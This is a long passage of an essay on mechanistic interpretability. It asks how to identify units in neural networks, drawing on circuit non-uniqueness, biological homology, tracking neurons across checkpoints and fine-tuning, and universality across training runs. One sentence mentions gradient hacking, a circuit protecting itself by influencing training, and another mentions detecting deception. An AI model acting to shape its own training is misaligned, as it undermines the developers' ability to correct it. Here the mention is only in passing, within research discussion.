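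Agreement between runs is only one sign of a good decomposition, since a method could make the same mistake every time. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct set to find. Networks learn well partly because many settings of their weights work, and there may also be many equally faithful decompositions. A component can therefore meet all four demands without being the only one that does. This gives some weight to their footnote about having to accept, as a philosophical matter, that true mechanisms exist in realistic networks.

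### Many circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested uniqueness directly in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the first network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first searched for circuits by testing every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 45,543 interpretations of the circuits, an average of about 536 per circuit.

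They also worked in the other direction, as in causal abstraction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tested just two of the several algorithms that compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These algorithms have different intermediate steps. If only the first input is true, both checks in the first algorithm succeed, but only one check in the second does. The researchers found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network so that every interchange intervention gave the predicted result, including matches for both algorithms.

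As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, which suggests that additional tasks limit the possible interpretations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

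These networks are tiny and perform simple tasks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. They say the burden is on others to show why the problem would go away. The two decompositions of the 67-million-parameter model disagree, which suggests that the problem persists at that size.

Their test for a circuit is also the easier one, in which everything outside the circuit is switched off. A circuit can pass this test even if switching some outside neurons back on would spoil the answer. Such circuits would fail the strict version of the third demand, so it might rule out some of the 85, but more than one could remain.

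### If several boundaries are equally good

One of several responses Méloux and colleagues consider is to require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and let people control it, not that it be unique. All 159 matches meet this standard for XOR, since each correctly predicts the results of swaps at its own location. But under this standard, a researcher can no longer infer from a perfect score that the network uses one algorithm and not another.

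Another response is to add stricter criteria. The simplest is to prefer the smallest circuit, but in their experiments this did not single out one explanation. It also seems odd to reject a very different account because it has one more neuron. They see more promise in a stronger form of causal abstraction, one that accounts for all the network's states and gives a causal reason for leaving any part out. They also suggest judging explanations by many criteria together, as cognitive neuroscientists do. Uniqueness may still be out of reach. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

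Williams and colleagues are less troubled by this, because biologists routinely describe one organism at several levels, from molecules to organs, without asking which level is the true one. Different decompositions of a network might likewise suit different purposes, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. This is a good reason not to expect one decomposition to serve every purpose, but it does not apply to the XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to be explained and the kind of simplification and still found incompatible answers.

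The boundary of a circuit need not be arbitrary even when several circuits suffice for the same behaviour. Suppose that a behaviour needs part A and at least one of B and C. The circuits that suffice are A with B, A with C, and all three together. No fact about the network makes one of these the real circuit, but all of them contain A, and removing A always destroys the behaviour. B and C are interchangeable, so removing only B leaves the behaviour intact. A researcher who reported only the circuit of A with B would hide that C can replace B.

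## Homology, or sameness by descent

Parts B and C can replace each other because they do the same job, but this is no evidence that they are alike in any other way. A fish's gills and a cow's lungs both take up oxygen, but anatomists don't count them as the same organ. Biologists identify an organ by tracing where it came from, not by what it does. Applying the same test to a network would not require agreement about what its units are for.

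### Owen's distinction and Darwin's explanation

The English anatomist Richard Owen defined "homologue" and "analogue" in lectures published in 1843. A homologue is "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". An analogue is a part of one animal that has the same function as a different part in another.

A bat's wing and a human arm are homologous. They have different uses, but both have one bone above the elbow, two below it, a set of small wrist bones and five digits. A bird's wing and an insect's wing are analogous. Both are used for flight, but the bird's wing is a limb with bones, muscles and feathers, while the insect's is a thin outgrowth of its hard outer covering.

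Owen thought that vertebrates were variations on an ideal plan, which he called the archetype. Charles Darwin replaced the plan with an ancestor in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Bats and people have the same arrangement of bones because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Most biologists now define homology by common ancestry, so calling two parts homologous is a claim about their history.

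Anyone claiming homology has to specify which trait the common ancestor had. The last common ancestor of birds and bats had forelimbs but did not fly, so their wings are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings.

Wings that evolved separately share the features flight needs, such as a large surface and low weight, but little else. Homologous parts also share details that their function does not require. Someone who knows that a human forearm has two bones can expect two in a whale's flipper, although swimming does not require two. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has stressed this difference, which means that grouping parts by descent can be more projectible than grouping them by function.

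### Evidence for a common ancestor

Most of the ancestors are extinct, so anatomists have to infer homology. In 1952 the German zoologist Adolf Remane listed the main criteria:

- The parts have the same position relative to their neighbours.
- They share detailed structure, especially details that do not matter to their function.
- A series of intermediate forms connects them, however different the two ends are.

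Intermediates matter most when form and function have both changed. Two of the three bones in the mammalian middle ear, the malleus and the incus, are homologous to the bones that form the jaw joint in reptiles. This is hard to recognize by comparing only a person's ear with a lizard's jaw, but fossils connect the two arrangements. *Morganucodon*, a small animal that lived about 200 million years ago, had the old jaw joint and the modern mammalian one side by side.

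Separate evolution sometimes produces detailed likeness too, so biologists also check whether a proposed homology fits the family tree that other traits support.

Owen also described serial homology, a relation between repeated parts of one body. Vertebrae are serial homologues, and so are an arm and a leg, which both have one bone followed by two. Repeated parts need not descend from a single earlier part. The usual explanation for their similarity is that an embryo uses much of the same genetic programme in several places.

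### Identity and form

Each embryo builds its organs anew, so something must give an organ the same identity in every generation. The evolutionary biologist Günter Wagner proposed in 2007 that this is the role of a "character identity network", a set of genes that regulate one another and together commit a group of cells to becoming a particular organ. Earlier signals determine where in the embryo the network switches on, and genes that act later shape the organ. Evolution can alter the signals and the shaping genes while the network stays the same, so the organ keeps its identity while its form varies.

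Insects show the difference between a body part's identity and its form. A butterfly has two pairs of wings, while a fly has one pair and, in place of the hind pair, two small knobs called halteres that help it balance. The gene *Ultrabithorax* is active in both the butterfly's hind wings and the fly's halteres. When geneticists disabled it in the segment of fruit flies that normally bears halteres, the flies grew a second pair of front wings there instead.

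Wagner's idea also helps when the older criteria conflict. The three digits of a bird's wing form in the embryo where five-fingered animals grow their second, third and fourth, but fossils of birds' dinosaur ancestors suggest that these digits are the first, second and third. Wagner and Jacques Gauthier proposed in 1999 that the programme for each digit had shifted by one place. If so, a digit's identity depends on its programme rather than its position in the embryo.

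Homologous organs can develop through different causes in different species, so a search for one conserved set of genes may fail. In "Character Identity Mechanisms" (2020), James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Wagner address this problem by replacing the gene network with a broader notion, a cohesive mechanism whose causal profile biologists can recognise and trace through evolution. The mechanism's components may differ between cell types, tissues and organs.

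### Kinds, clusters or individuals

Biologists who agree that two organs are homologous can still disagree about what sort of group homologues form. Griffiths (1999), in "Squaring the Circle", argues that they form natural kinds with a historical essence, which is their line of descent rather than an internal structure like that of gold atoms. Members may look quite different, but the kind supports predictions because descendants keep what their ancestors had unless something changes it. On this view, an exact duplicate of a horse's leg that arose with no connection to horses would not be a horse's leg.

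Others treat homologues as homeostatic property clusters, a view Leandro Assis and Ingo Brigandt defended in 2009. On this view, common descent and shared ways of developing are among the causes that hold the cluster together, and members can belong to a greater or lesser degree.

Michael Ghiselin (1974) and David Hull (1978) argued that a species is an individual rather than a kind, a particular thing with a beginning, an end and a location, and that organisms are its parts. Gold can form anywhere and still be gold. But if a bird just like the dodo evolved tomorrow from pigeons in Peru, it would not be a dodo, because the dodo lineage ended in the seventeenth century. By the same reasoning, "the vertebrate forelimb" names one thing scattered across millions of animals, much as the English language is scattered across its speakers.

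These positions lead to the same predictions for most organs, but they differ on things that are similar without being related by descent. A cluster theorist can put such things in one kind if similar causes make their properties occur together, but Griffiths, Ghiselin and Hull cannot.

### What can count as descent in a network

These authors wrote about organisms, so we have to decide what counts as ancestry in a network. The rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* likens studying several networks to comparative anatomy, and following one network through training to developmental anatomy. Development and evolution are distinct in biology, and networks have a version of each.

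Researchers save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Each neuron keeps the same layer and number throughout, and each training step changes its weights only slightly, so neuron 340 of layer 12 at one checkpoint is continuous with neuron 340 of layer 12 at the next. A biologist would call this growth, because the two neurons are more like one frog's leg at two ages than like the legs of a frog and a lizard.

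Continuity of address is also very easy to satisfy, because any neuron, or any arbitrary pair of neurons, can be traced back to its random initial weights. A researcher can use it to match a later neuron to an earlier one, but not to determine whether that neuron, or that pair, is a unit. Descent therefore helps only with sameness and doesn't settle where a unit's boundaries lie.

Classifying heads by descent can give a different result from classifying them by a cluster of shared properties. Yin and Steinhardt found that many heads that represent whole tasks began as induction heads. These heads no longer have the properties that would place them in the induction-head cluster, but by descent they are the same heads with a new function, like the ear bones that evolved from jaw bones.

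Neurons in a base model and its fine-tuned versions come closest to being homologous in the biological sense. Developers copy the base model's weights and train each copy further on different data, for instance to hold conversations or write code. The copies change independently, like species that have separated. Fine-tuning does not renumber the neurons, so we know that neurons at the same address in two versions descend from the same base neuron, without having to infer it from their similarity. Developers sometimes average the weights of several fine-tuned models, and each neuron in the resulting model then has several parents.

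Repeated parts of one network are a harder case. The 25 induction heads in Pythia-1.4b started from different random weights, and no training step copied one into another. They resemble serial homologues because the architecture repeats the same attention-head template many times. But the template specifies only how attention heads work in general, and each head acquired the induction pattern separately. They are therefore serially homologous as attention heads but only analogous as induction heads, just as bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings.

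Two networks trained separately from different random weights share no ancestor, even if they have the same architecture and training data, so any similarity between their units is analogy rather than homology. Griffiths would therefore have to put matching units from two runs into different kinds, whereas a cluster theorist could put them in the same kind.

### What fine-tuned models inherit

If inheritance in networks is as conservative as it is in animals, knowing a neuron's role in the base model should help predict its role after fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the base model and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

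A part can also keep its identity and gain a new use. Models fine-tuned for reasoning often backtrack, meaning they stop mid-argument and try another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* traces this partly to a direction already present in the residual stream of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the direction to the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model derived from the base model, makes it backtrack, but adding it to the base model does not. Classifying directions by their effects would therefore give the two models different units, while classifying them by descent would give a single direction that the rest of the network uses differently after fine-tuning.

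*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also reconstructed the activations of its chat version surprisingly well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, but failed for Gemma v1 2B. Even for Mistral and Qwen, they did badly on the fewer than 1% of activations that were unusually large. Adapting the Mistral autoencoder to the chat model took 5 million activations, while training a comparable one from scratch took 800 million tokens.

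Despite the failure for Gemma, its chat version still has homologues of the base model's neurons, because it inherited the same neurons at the same addresses, as Mistral's did. But descent predicted little about how well the autoencoder performed on Gemma, so how much similarity survives fine-tuning has to be measured for each model.

*Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task* (Lin, 2024) compared a copy of GPT-2 that was pretrained and then fine-tuned on a task with a copy that learned the same task from scratch. The fine-tuned model relied heavily on its pretrained representations, especially in its later layers, while the other developed mechanisms more specific to the task. Training on the same task therefore did not produce the same parts. But pretraining also gave the first model much more text to learn from, so the comparison cannot separate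 the effect of ancestry from the effect of having learned more.

### Following one unit through checkpoints

Biologists would envy the record that checkpoints provide. A researcher who wants to know whether a late unit is the same as an early one can use it as follows:

1. Choose a unit with a fixed address, such as one neuron, and collect the saved checkpoints.
2. Run the same texts through every checkpoint and record which words make the unit fire.
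3. Compare neighbouring checkpoints by what makes the unit fire, the direction it adds to the residual stream, and the effect of ablating it.
4. Compare the unit with other neurons in the same layer, to see how much likeness occurs between unrelated neurons.
5. Wherever the likeness between neighbours falls sharply, look for a checkpoint in between.

Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019) offered a method for the second and third steps. They described each neuron by the distribution of tokens that activate it across many passages, so they could measure how far that distribution shifts between stages of training.

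In an invented example, a neuron fires on words about sails, ships and harbours. The overlap between two checkpoints is the share of firings their distributions have in common, calculated by taking the smaller share for each group of words and adding these shares.

| Checkpoint (invented figures) | Sails | Ships | Harbours | Overlap with the previous checkpoint | Overlap with checkpoint 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
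| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | n/a | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 0% |

If unrelated neurons in the layer typically overlap by 10%, each step shows strong continuity, yet the neuron at the first checkpoint has nothing in common with the neuron at the last. Descent carries through the whole series of steps even though similarity does not, so the neuron passes the test of intermediates but would fail a direct comparison. A researcher who had saved only checkpoints 1 and 4 would probably conclude that the original unit had disappeared.

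The procedure is harder to apply when a unit seems to divide. Suppose that at a fifth checkpoint neuron 340 fires only on harbours, and neuron 512, which had been almost silent, fires on ships. Judged by firing, the unit has split in two, but the weights of neuron 512 did not come from neuron 340, so by descent an unrelated neuron has taken over part of the unit's role. One could test how much this change depended on neuron 340 by going back to checkpoint 4, ablating that neuron and training again. If neuron 512 still comes to fire on ships, the change probably depended little on neuron 340.

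Real division happens only when someone copies weights. In Net2Net (2015), Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens widened a trained network by duplicating neurons. As with the two identical attention heads, the network's function stays the same if the copies split the original's output weight. The copies need a small random difference, because identical neurons would receive identical updates and never diverge. This resembles gene duplication, in which a spare copy of a gene can evolve a new function. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a variant in which several new neurons each inherit part of one parent neuron's weights, so the network gets wider while the number of non-zero weights stays constant.

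Units without an address are even harder to trace through training. Latents have no address, because dictionaries trained on two checkpoints may order their directions differently or contain different ones. Using one dictionary for every checkpoint avoids this, but then if a latent stops activating, the network may have lost the feature, or the feature may now lie along a different direction that the old encoder misses. The parts of a circuit do have addresses, but which parts belong to the circuit can change. If training replaces a circuit's heads one by one while the circuit's behaviour stays constant, each head has a clear history, but no head's history is the history of the circuit.

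### A neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself"

The growth of neurons is central to Cammarata's October 2026 essay. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", later also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and compares it to a branch growing smaller branches. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture, but its history shows that each new response was close to an earlier one.

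*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) reports a longer chain in an image model. The response of a neuron for rapeseed flowers extended to other yellow things through colour, to balls through roundness, and to dogs and eventually broccoli through things found in flower fields.

History is not always needed to explain a strange mixture. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) describes Cammarata's new account of the neuron for cats' faces and car fronts. In this account, the neuron responds to sharp V shapes that open outwards, including foxes' faces, some flames and jets of water, and is suppressed by round shapes. Cats and cars share the V shape, so one label covers both. "Iy" and "do it yourself" share no such property, and are united by the path through "diy".

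An observer can find a chain of associations between almost any two words, so a plausible path proposed after the fact is weak evidence against superposition. Training checkpoints allow a stronger test. Suppose that 60 neurons each have three distinct groups of responses, and a judge who has not seen the checkpoints guesses from meaning alone the order in which each neuron acquired them. There are six possible orders, so random guessing would get about 10 of the 60 right. If the judge gets 45 right, the paths reflect how the neurons grew, and if the judge gets 12 right, the observer probably invented them. Cammarata says that the branching pattern now holds up wherever neurons have been watched over training, but an observer who already expects branching may see it too easily.

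Cammarata also trained improved versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small network one neuron covers many kinds of car, while larger networks have many neurons for particular cars. The essay describes the single neuron as differentiating when it has more room, but the networks come from separate training runs, so the specific car neurons in a large network do not descend from the general one in a small network. They are analogues that cover the same cars in finer detail.

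The same caution applies to an experiment in which Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 from scratch with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. The layer's 10 neurons covered broader patterns rather than unrelated ones, and according to 高 one neuron for curves and rings served the function of ten detectors for curves at particular angles. This is good evidence about what a network learns when a layer has few neurons. To show that the ten detectors would merge into one, researchers would have to shrink a network that already had them and follow its neurons through further training.

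The estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 7% more have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata explains in a note that these shares depend on the layer, on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The software used to count jobs also looked only at earlier text, so it reported unrelated jobs for this neuron when the neuron was often firing because the next word was "boat". Among strong activations alone, the share without arbitrary mixtures was closer to 97%, in fairly small samples.

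Counting by descent would make the figure higher, because every offshoot of a growing neuron belongs to the same lineage. The figure would also be less informative, since a neuron that had switched from responding to sails to responding to harbours would always count as one unit. The audits avoid this by testing what the neuron does now. In a related test that DeepTech深科技 reports, AI agents used descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons to write new examples that should activate them and similar examples that should not. Among the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the new positive examples activated the neuron strongly, and so did 11% of the near misses, which are a harder comparison than random text. In late November 2026, inneratom-ai planned to test the 90% claim with its own labelling study.

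### Whether training selects circuits

If circuits competed and left descendants, common descent would determine which circuits count as the same, as it does for organs. The November 2026 essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius calls this idea circuit Darwinism. In its most dramatic version, a circuit could protect itself by influencing training, which AI safety researchers call gradient hacking.

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that natural selection requires things to vary, the variation to affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring to resemble their parents. Circuits in a network do vary, and some reduce the loss more than others. But they have no offspring, since no feature or circuit turns spare neurons into copies of itself. Critics similarly objected that the competing groups of neurons in the brain in Gerald Edelman's theory of neural Darwinism (1987) do not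 reproduce. A circuit can still survive, and one can call that selection in a weaker sense, as when a sieve selects the larger stones.

Even the weaker sense fits gradient descent poorly. Evolution tries out random changes and keeps some of them. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* points out that gradient descent instead tunes every weight to improve performance on each training example, and averages these changes over many examples. A circuit therefore does not have to be kept or lost as a whole. Suppose two circuits share a weight, and the examples that use one circuit would raise it by 0.03 while those that use the other would lower it by 0.02. If these changes simply add, the weight rises by 0.01, which is a compromise between the two circuits.

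Whether a circuit survives training also depends on where one draws its boundaries. Suppose a behaviour needs part A and either B or C. If training weakens B until it no longer matters, the circuit made of A and B has died, but the circuit made of A and C survives, and so does the larger circuit that allowed either. CarolusRenniusVitellius came to doubt circuit Darwinism for reasons like this. Its predictions change with what counts as a circuit and as its environment, and the obvious choices do not seem consistent. The essay also distinguishes two pictures of where circuits come from. On the "prune" picture, training might remove circuits from a large initial stock. On the "precipitate" picture, circuits might form gradually out of weights that had no such organisation. Only on the pruning picture is there a population for selection to act on at the start.

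The essay looks for circuits by finding parts that training selects together, on the intuition that such parts "live together, die together". A direct test would be to ablate one part, B, at a checkpoint, continue training, and see which other parts fade under weight decay. If a head in an earlier layer fades within a few thousand steps while its neighbours stay unchanged, the head depended on B to persist. This would give a circuit's boundary from the network's training history, without assuming one beforehand. The test could also group parts that only serve the same kind of text, so the researcher would have to repeat it with different training data. The essay presents its own version as an incomplete synthesis.

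Whole models meet Lewontin's conditions much better than circuits do. Developers copy a base model, vary the copies by fine-tuning, and make further copies of those that do well. A fine-tuned model resembles its parent, and some models have many descendants while others have none. Because developers copy all of the weights together, a circuit in a popular base model can spread to thousands of descendants even if it contributes nothing to the model's success.

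## The same units in separately trained networks

Octopuses and people both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells. Their last common ancestor had no such eye, so the similarity is an analogy that arose from similar demands. "Camera eye" is still a useful category. If an unfamiliar animal has one, we can expect it to have a lens and some way of focusing, because the eye would work badly without them. The category predicts little about details that seeing does not require. For example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells in people, which leaves a blind spot, but behind them in octopuses.

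Two networks trained from different random weights do not inherit their units from a common source. If both learn the same unit, it may belong to a kind that the task defines, as the function of seeing defines the camera eye. The number of such kinds depends on how much the task determines a network's internal structure.

### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three speculative claims about neural networks, modelled on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. One became known as the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

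They pointed to curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved line at a particular angle, which appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, image classifiers with different architectures. High-low frequency detectors appeared in all four as well. These neurons respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such neurons, so their recurrence is harder to explain as people finding what they were looking for.

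Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They warned that a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body could be highly correlated but still be different features. A convincing case would require matching features across several layers of several models and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, they would have to study each important model separately.

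Researchers now distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines weak universality as models converging on the same algorithms or recurring patterns, even if they encode them differently, and strong universality as models converging on the same internal representations. The review concludes that the hypothesis holds in some settings and fails in others.

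### Recurrence as part of a definition

Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. "Reliably" has to mean across training runs, so features in this sense recur across networks by definition, not as an empirical finding. It remains an open question how much of a given network consists of such features. A network might have a few of them and a great deal of structure that appears in no other run.

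Elhage and colleagues admitted that their definition of a feature is slightly circular, and the circularity appears when one compares separately trained networks. Suppose that one network has a neuron for cars, another has one for red cars, and a third has one for cars and vans. Whether these networks reliably devote a neuron to the same property depends on what counts as the same property, which the definition was supposed to settle. A fixed matching rule removes the circularity. If two neurons count as the same when their activations have a correlation above 0.9 on a given set of pictures, one can compare the networks without knowing in advance what the features are. However, the number of features then depends on the rule.

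"Sufficiently large" causes more problems, because someone who expects a feature can respond to every failure to find it by asking for a larger network. The definition also assumes that a neuron that appears at one network size will appear at all larger sizes. But in larger networks, several more specific neurons replaced Cammarata's single car neuron. If that pattern continued, "car" might be a feature at one size but not at a larger one.

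### How researchers match units

The usual method is to run the same inputs through both networks and correlate the activations of each neuron in one with those of each neuron in the other. If v and w are the activations of two neurons, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the correlation is

ρ = E[(v − μ_v)·(w − μ_w)] / (σ_v·σ_w)

where E is the average over all inputs. The result is 1 if the two always rise and fall in proportion, and doubling one neuron's output does not change it.

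The researcher then pairs the neurons. Greedy matching pairs each neuron in network A with the most similar neuron in network B, even if that neuron is already in another pair. One-to-one matching uses each neuron at most once and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

| Correlations (invented figures) | B1, a face detector | B2, a fur detector |
|---|---|---|
| A1, a face detector | 0.9 | 0.1 |
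| A2, a face detector | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Greedy matching pairs both A neurons with B1, so both have a partner above 0.5. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 0.1 + 0.8, and only A1 has a partner above 0.5. The methods disagree because network A uses two neurons where network B uses one. Any method for deciding sameness therefore has to assume an answer to the boundary question.

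A neuron's best match among many candidates can have a high correlation by chance, or because all neurons share some broad tendency, so the raw correlation needs a baseline. A common baseline replaces the neurons of network B with random mixtures of those neurons. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.7 among the real neurons and 0.3 among the mixtures, the excess is 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would count this neuron as shared if applied to the raw correlation but not if applied to the excess.

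Another approach compares neurons in two language models with the same vocabulary by which next words each neuron makes more or less likely. This avoids comparing directions in the two residual streams, which are not directly comparable because one can rotate a whole stream without changing what the model computes.

### Individual neurons in image and language models

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an AlexNet-style classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. Each copy classified about 58.7% of test images correctly. When two of the copies were compared, 17% of first-layer neurons in one had no correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. Even the worst-matched first-layer neurons had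 correlations near 0.3, so a threshold of 0.25 would have left almost none of them unmatched.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other. This took 4.7 neurons on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The method worked poorly in later layers, for reasons they did not fully understand. They concluded that the networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but represent them with different axes. For the early layers, then, a small group of neurons is a better candidate for the recurring unit than a single neuron.

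The count was lower in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, using 100 million tokens of text. They measured each neuron's excess over random mixtures and set the threshold at 0.5, though they noted that there is "no principled threshold". In one version of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers had kept the architecture and data the same to make universal neurons as likely as possible, so they expected less agreement between models that differ more.

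The neurons that passed also tended to have larger weights than other neurons and to fire less often but more strongly. Most had a clear interpretation and belonged to a few families, such as neurons that respond to a particular word, a grammatical form or places in Canada. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron responded most strongly to the letter alone and second most strongly to words beginning with it.

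Comparing neurons by their effects showed more regularity. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a coherent set of words, such as years between 1700 and 2050, became steadily more common from about halfway through the network. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such sets outnumbered them. So the networks have similar kinds of neurons at similar depths, although about 99% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have no close counterpart in the other models.

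Gurnee and colleagues took the low count as further evidence that neurons are the wrong units for most behaviours. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a neuron that appears in only one network may still be a good unit for explaining that network without belonging to a kind that spans networks. Similarly, the panda's "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone, is a real part of the panda even though few other animals have anything like it.

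Later work has tested both the neurons and the reason for the low count. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. The neurons were highly stable between checkpoints, and ablating them significantly affected the models' predictions. The paper also cites Lan and colleagues (2025), who found significant agreement between models in the latents of sparse autoencoders, though two autoencoders trained on the same network can also disagree.

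*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) attributes part of the mismatch to the freedom to rotate the residual stream. Two training runs learn the same features in the sense that a rotation aligns their directions, which otherwise disagree. The paper predicts that, after this correction, tools that work on activations will transfer between models better than tools that work on weights, such as the ablation of particular components. This held in the models it tested, which ranged from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, but these are far smaller than current models.

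### One algorithm with different parts

Toy tasks allow a more exact test because mathematicians already know the possible solutions. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations that one can perform one after another. One group consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

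They found that networks solve the task as follows:

1. Convert each input, a and b, into a matrix, using a scheme in which multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. Mathematicians call such a scheme a representation of the group.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for the answer.
3. Compare the product with every candidate c, using a score that is highest when c is the right answer.

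A clock face shows why networks can do this differently. One way to add hours is to turn each hour into a rotation of 30° and add the angles. Seven hours is 210° and eight is 240°, which add up to 450°, or 90° past a full turn, and that is three o'clock. Another way is to use 150° for each hour. Seven hours is then 1,050° and eight is 1,200°, which add up to 90° after removing full turns, and three hours is also 90°. Both schemes always give the right hour, and nothing in the task favours either.

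Larger groups also have several representations that a network can use. Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups, with two architectures and four random starts for each, and every network used a version of the algorithm. The representations a network used varied from run to run, even with the same data and architecture. Across 50 runs on the rearrangements of five objects, two representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and one never appeared. Most of these networks used two representations, but some used more. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks, although they had more parameters.

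Chughtai and colleagues read this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong version. The task determines which representations a network can learn, and chance seems to determine which of these it does learn. Each possible representation is therefore a good candidate for a kind defined by the demands of the task. A researcher who studied only one network would find some of them and might assume there were no others.

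Two solutions can also look more different than they are. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on clock arithmetic learned quite separate circuits, which seemed to be evidence against even the weak form of universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined such networks and found that the sums their neurons compute before the nonlinearity have equivalent geometry and topology. By that standard the circuits are variants of one solution, and the paper concludes that the universality hypothesis may be true.

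In language models the algorithm also recurs more reliably than the parts. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithms for several tasks, and the types of component that carry them out, tend to replicate in models of different sizes. Circuit size grew with model size and could fluctuate a good deal during training while the algorithm stayed the same. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that models of computer code had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but differed in which layers processed those concepts and in how the circuits built up from layer to layer. Anyone who claims that "the circuit" recurs therefore has to specify which of these features they mean.

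### Whole representations that converge

The best-known claim about agreement between networks concerns whole layers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data.

Huh and colleagues compare networks by which items each one places close together. For each item, they list the nearest neighbours in each network and count how many the lists have in common. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. The researchers then gave pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours for the captions matched the image models' neighbours for the pictures. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers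 leave open whether that is strong or weak agreement. With ten neighbours per item, 0.16 means sharing 1.6 of the ten on average. In a set of 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.1 of the ten.

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons for the trend. A network that must solve many tasks has fewer workable representations, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which each event has exactly one picture and one word. Certain training methods make the similarity of two items equal, up to a constant, to log[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))], which measures how much more often the items occur together than they would by chance. If fog and lighthouses each occur in 10% of scenes and together in 4%, the ratio is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. The words "fog" and "lighthouse" have the same ratio as the pictures,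 so a vision network and a language network learn the same similarity. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions produced better agreement.

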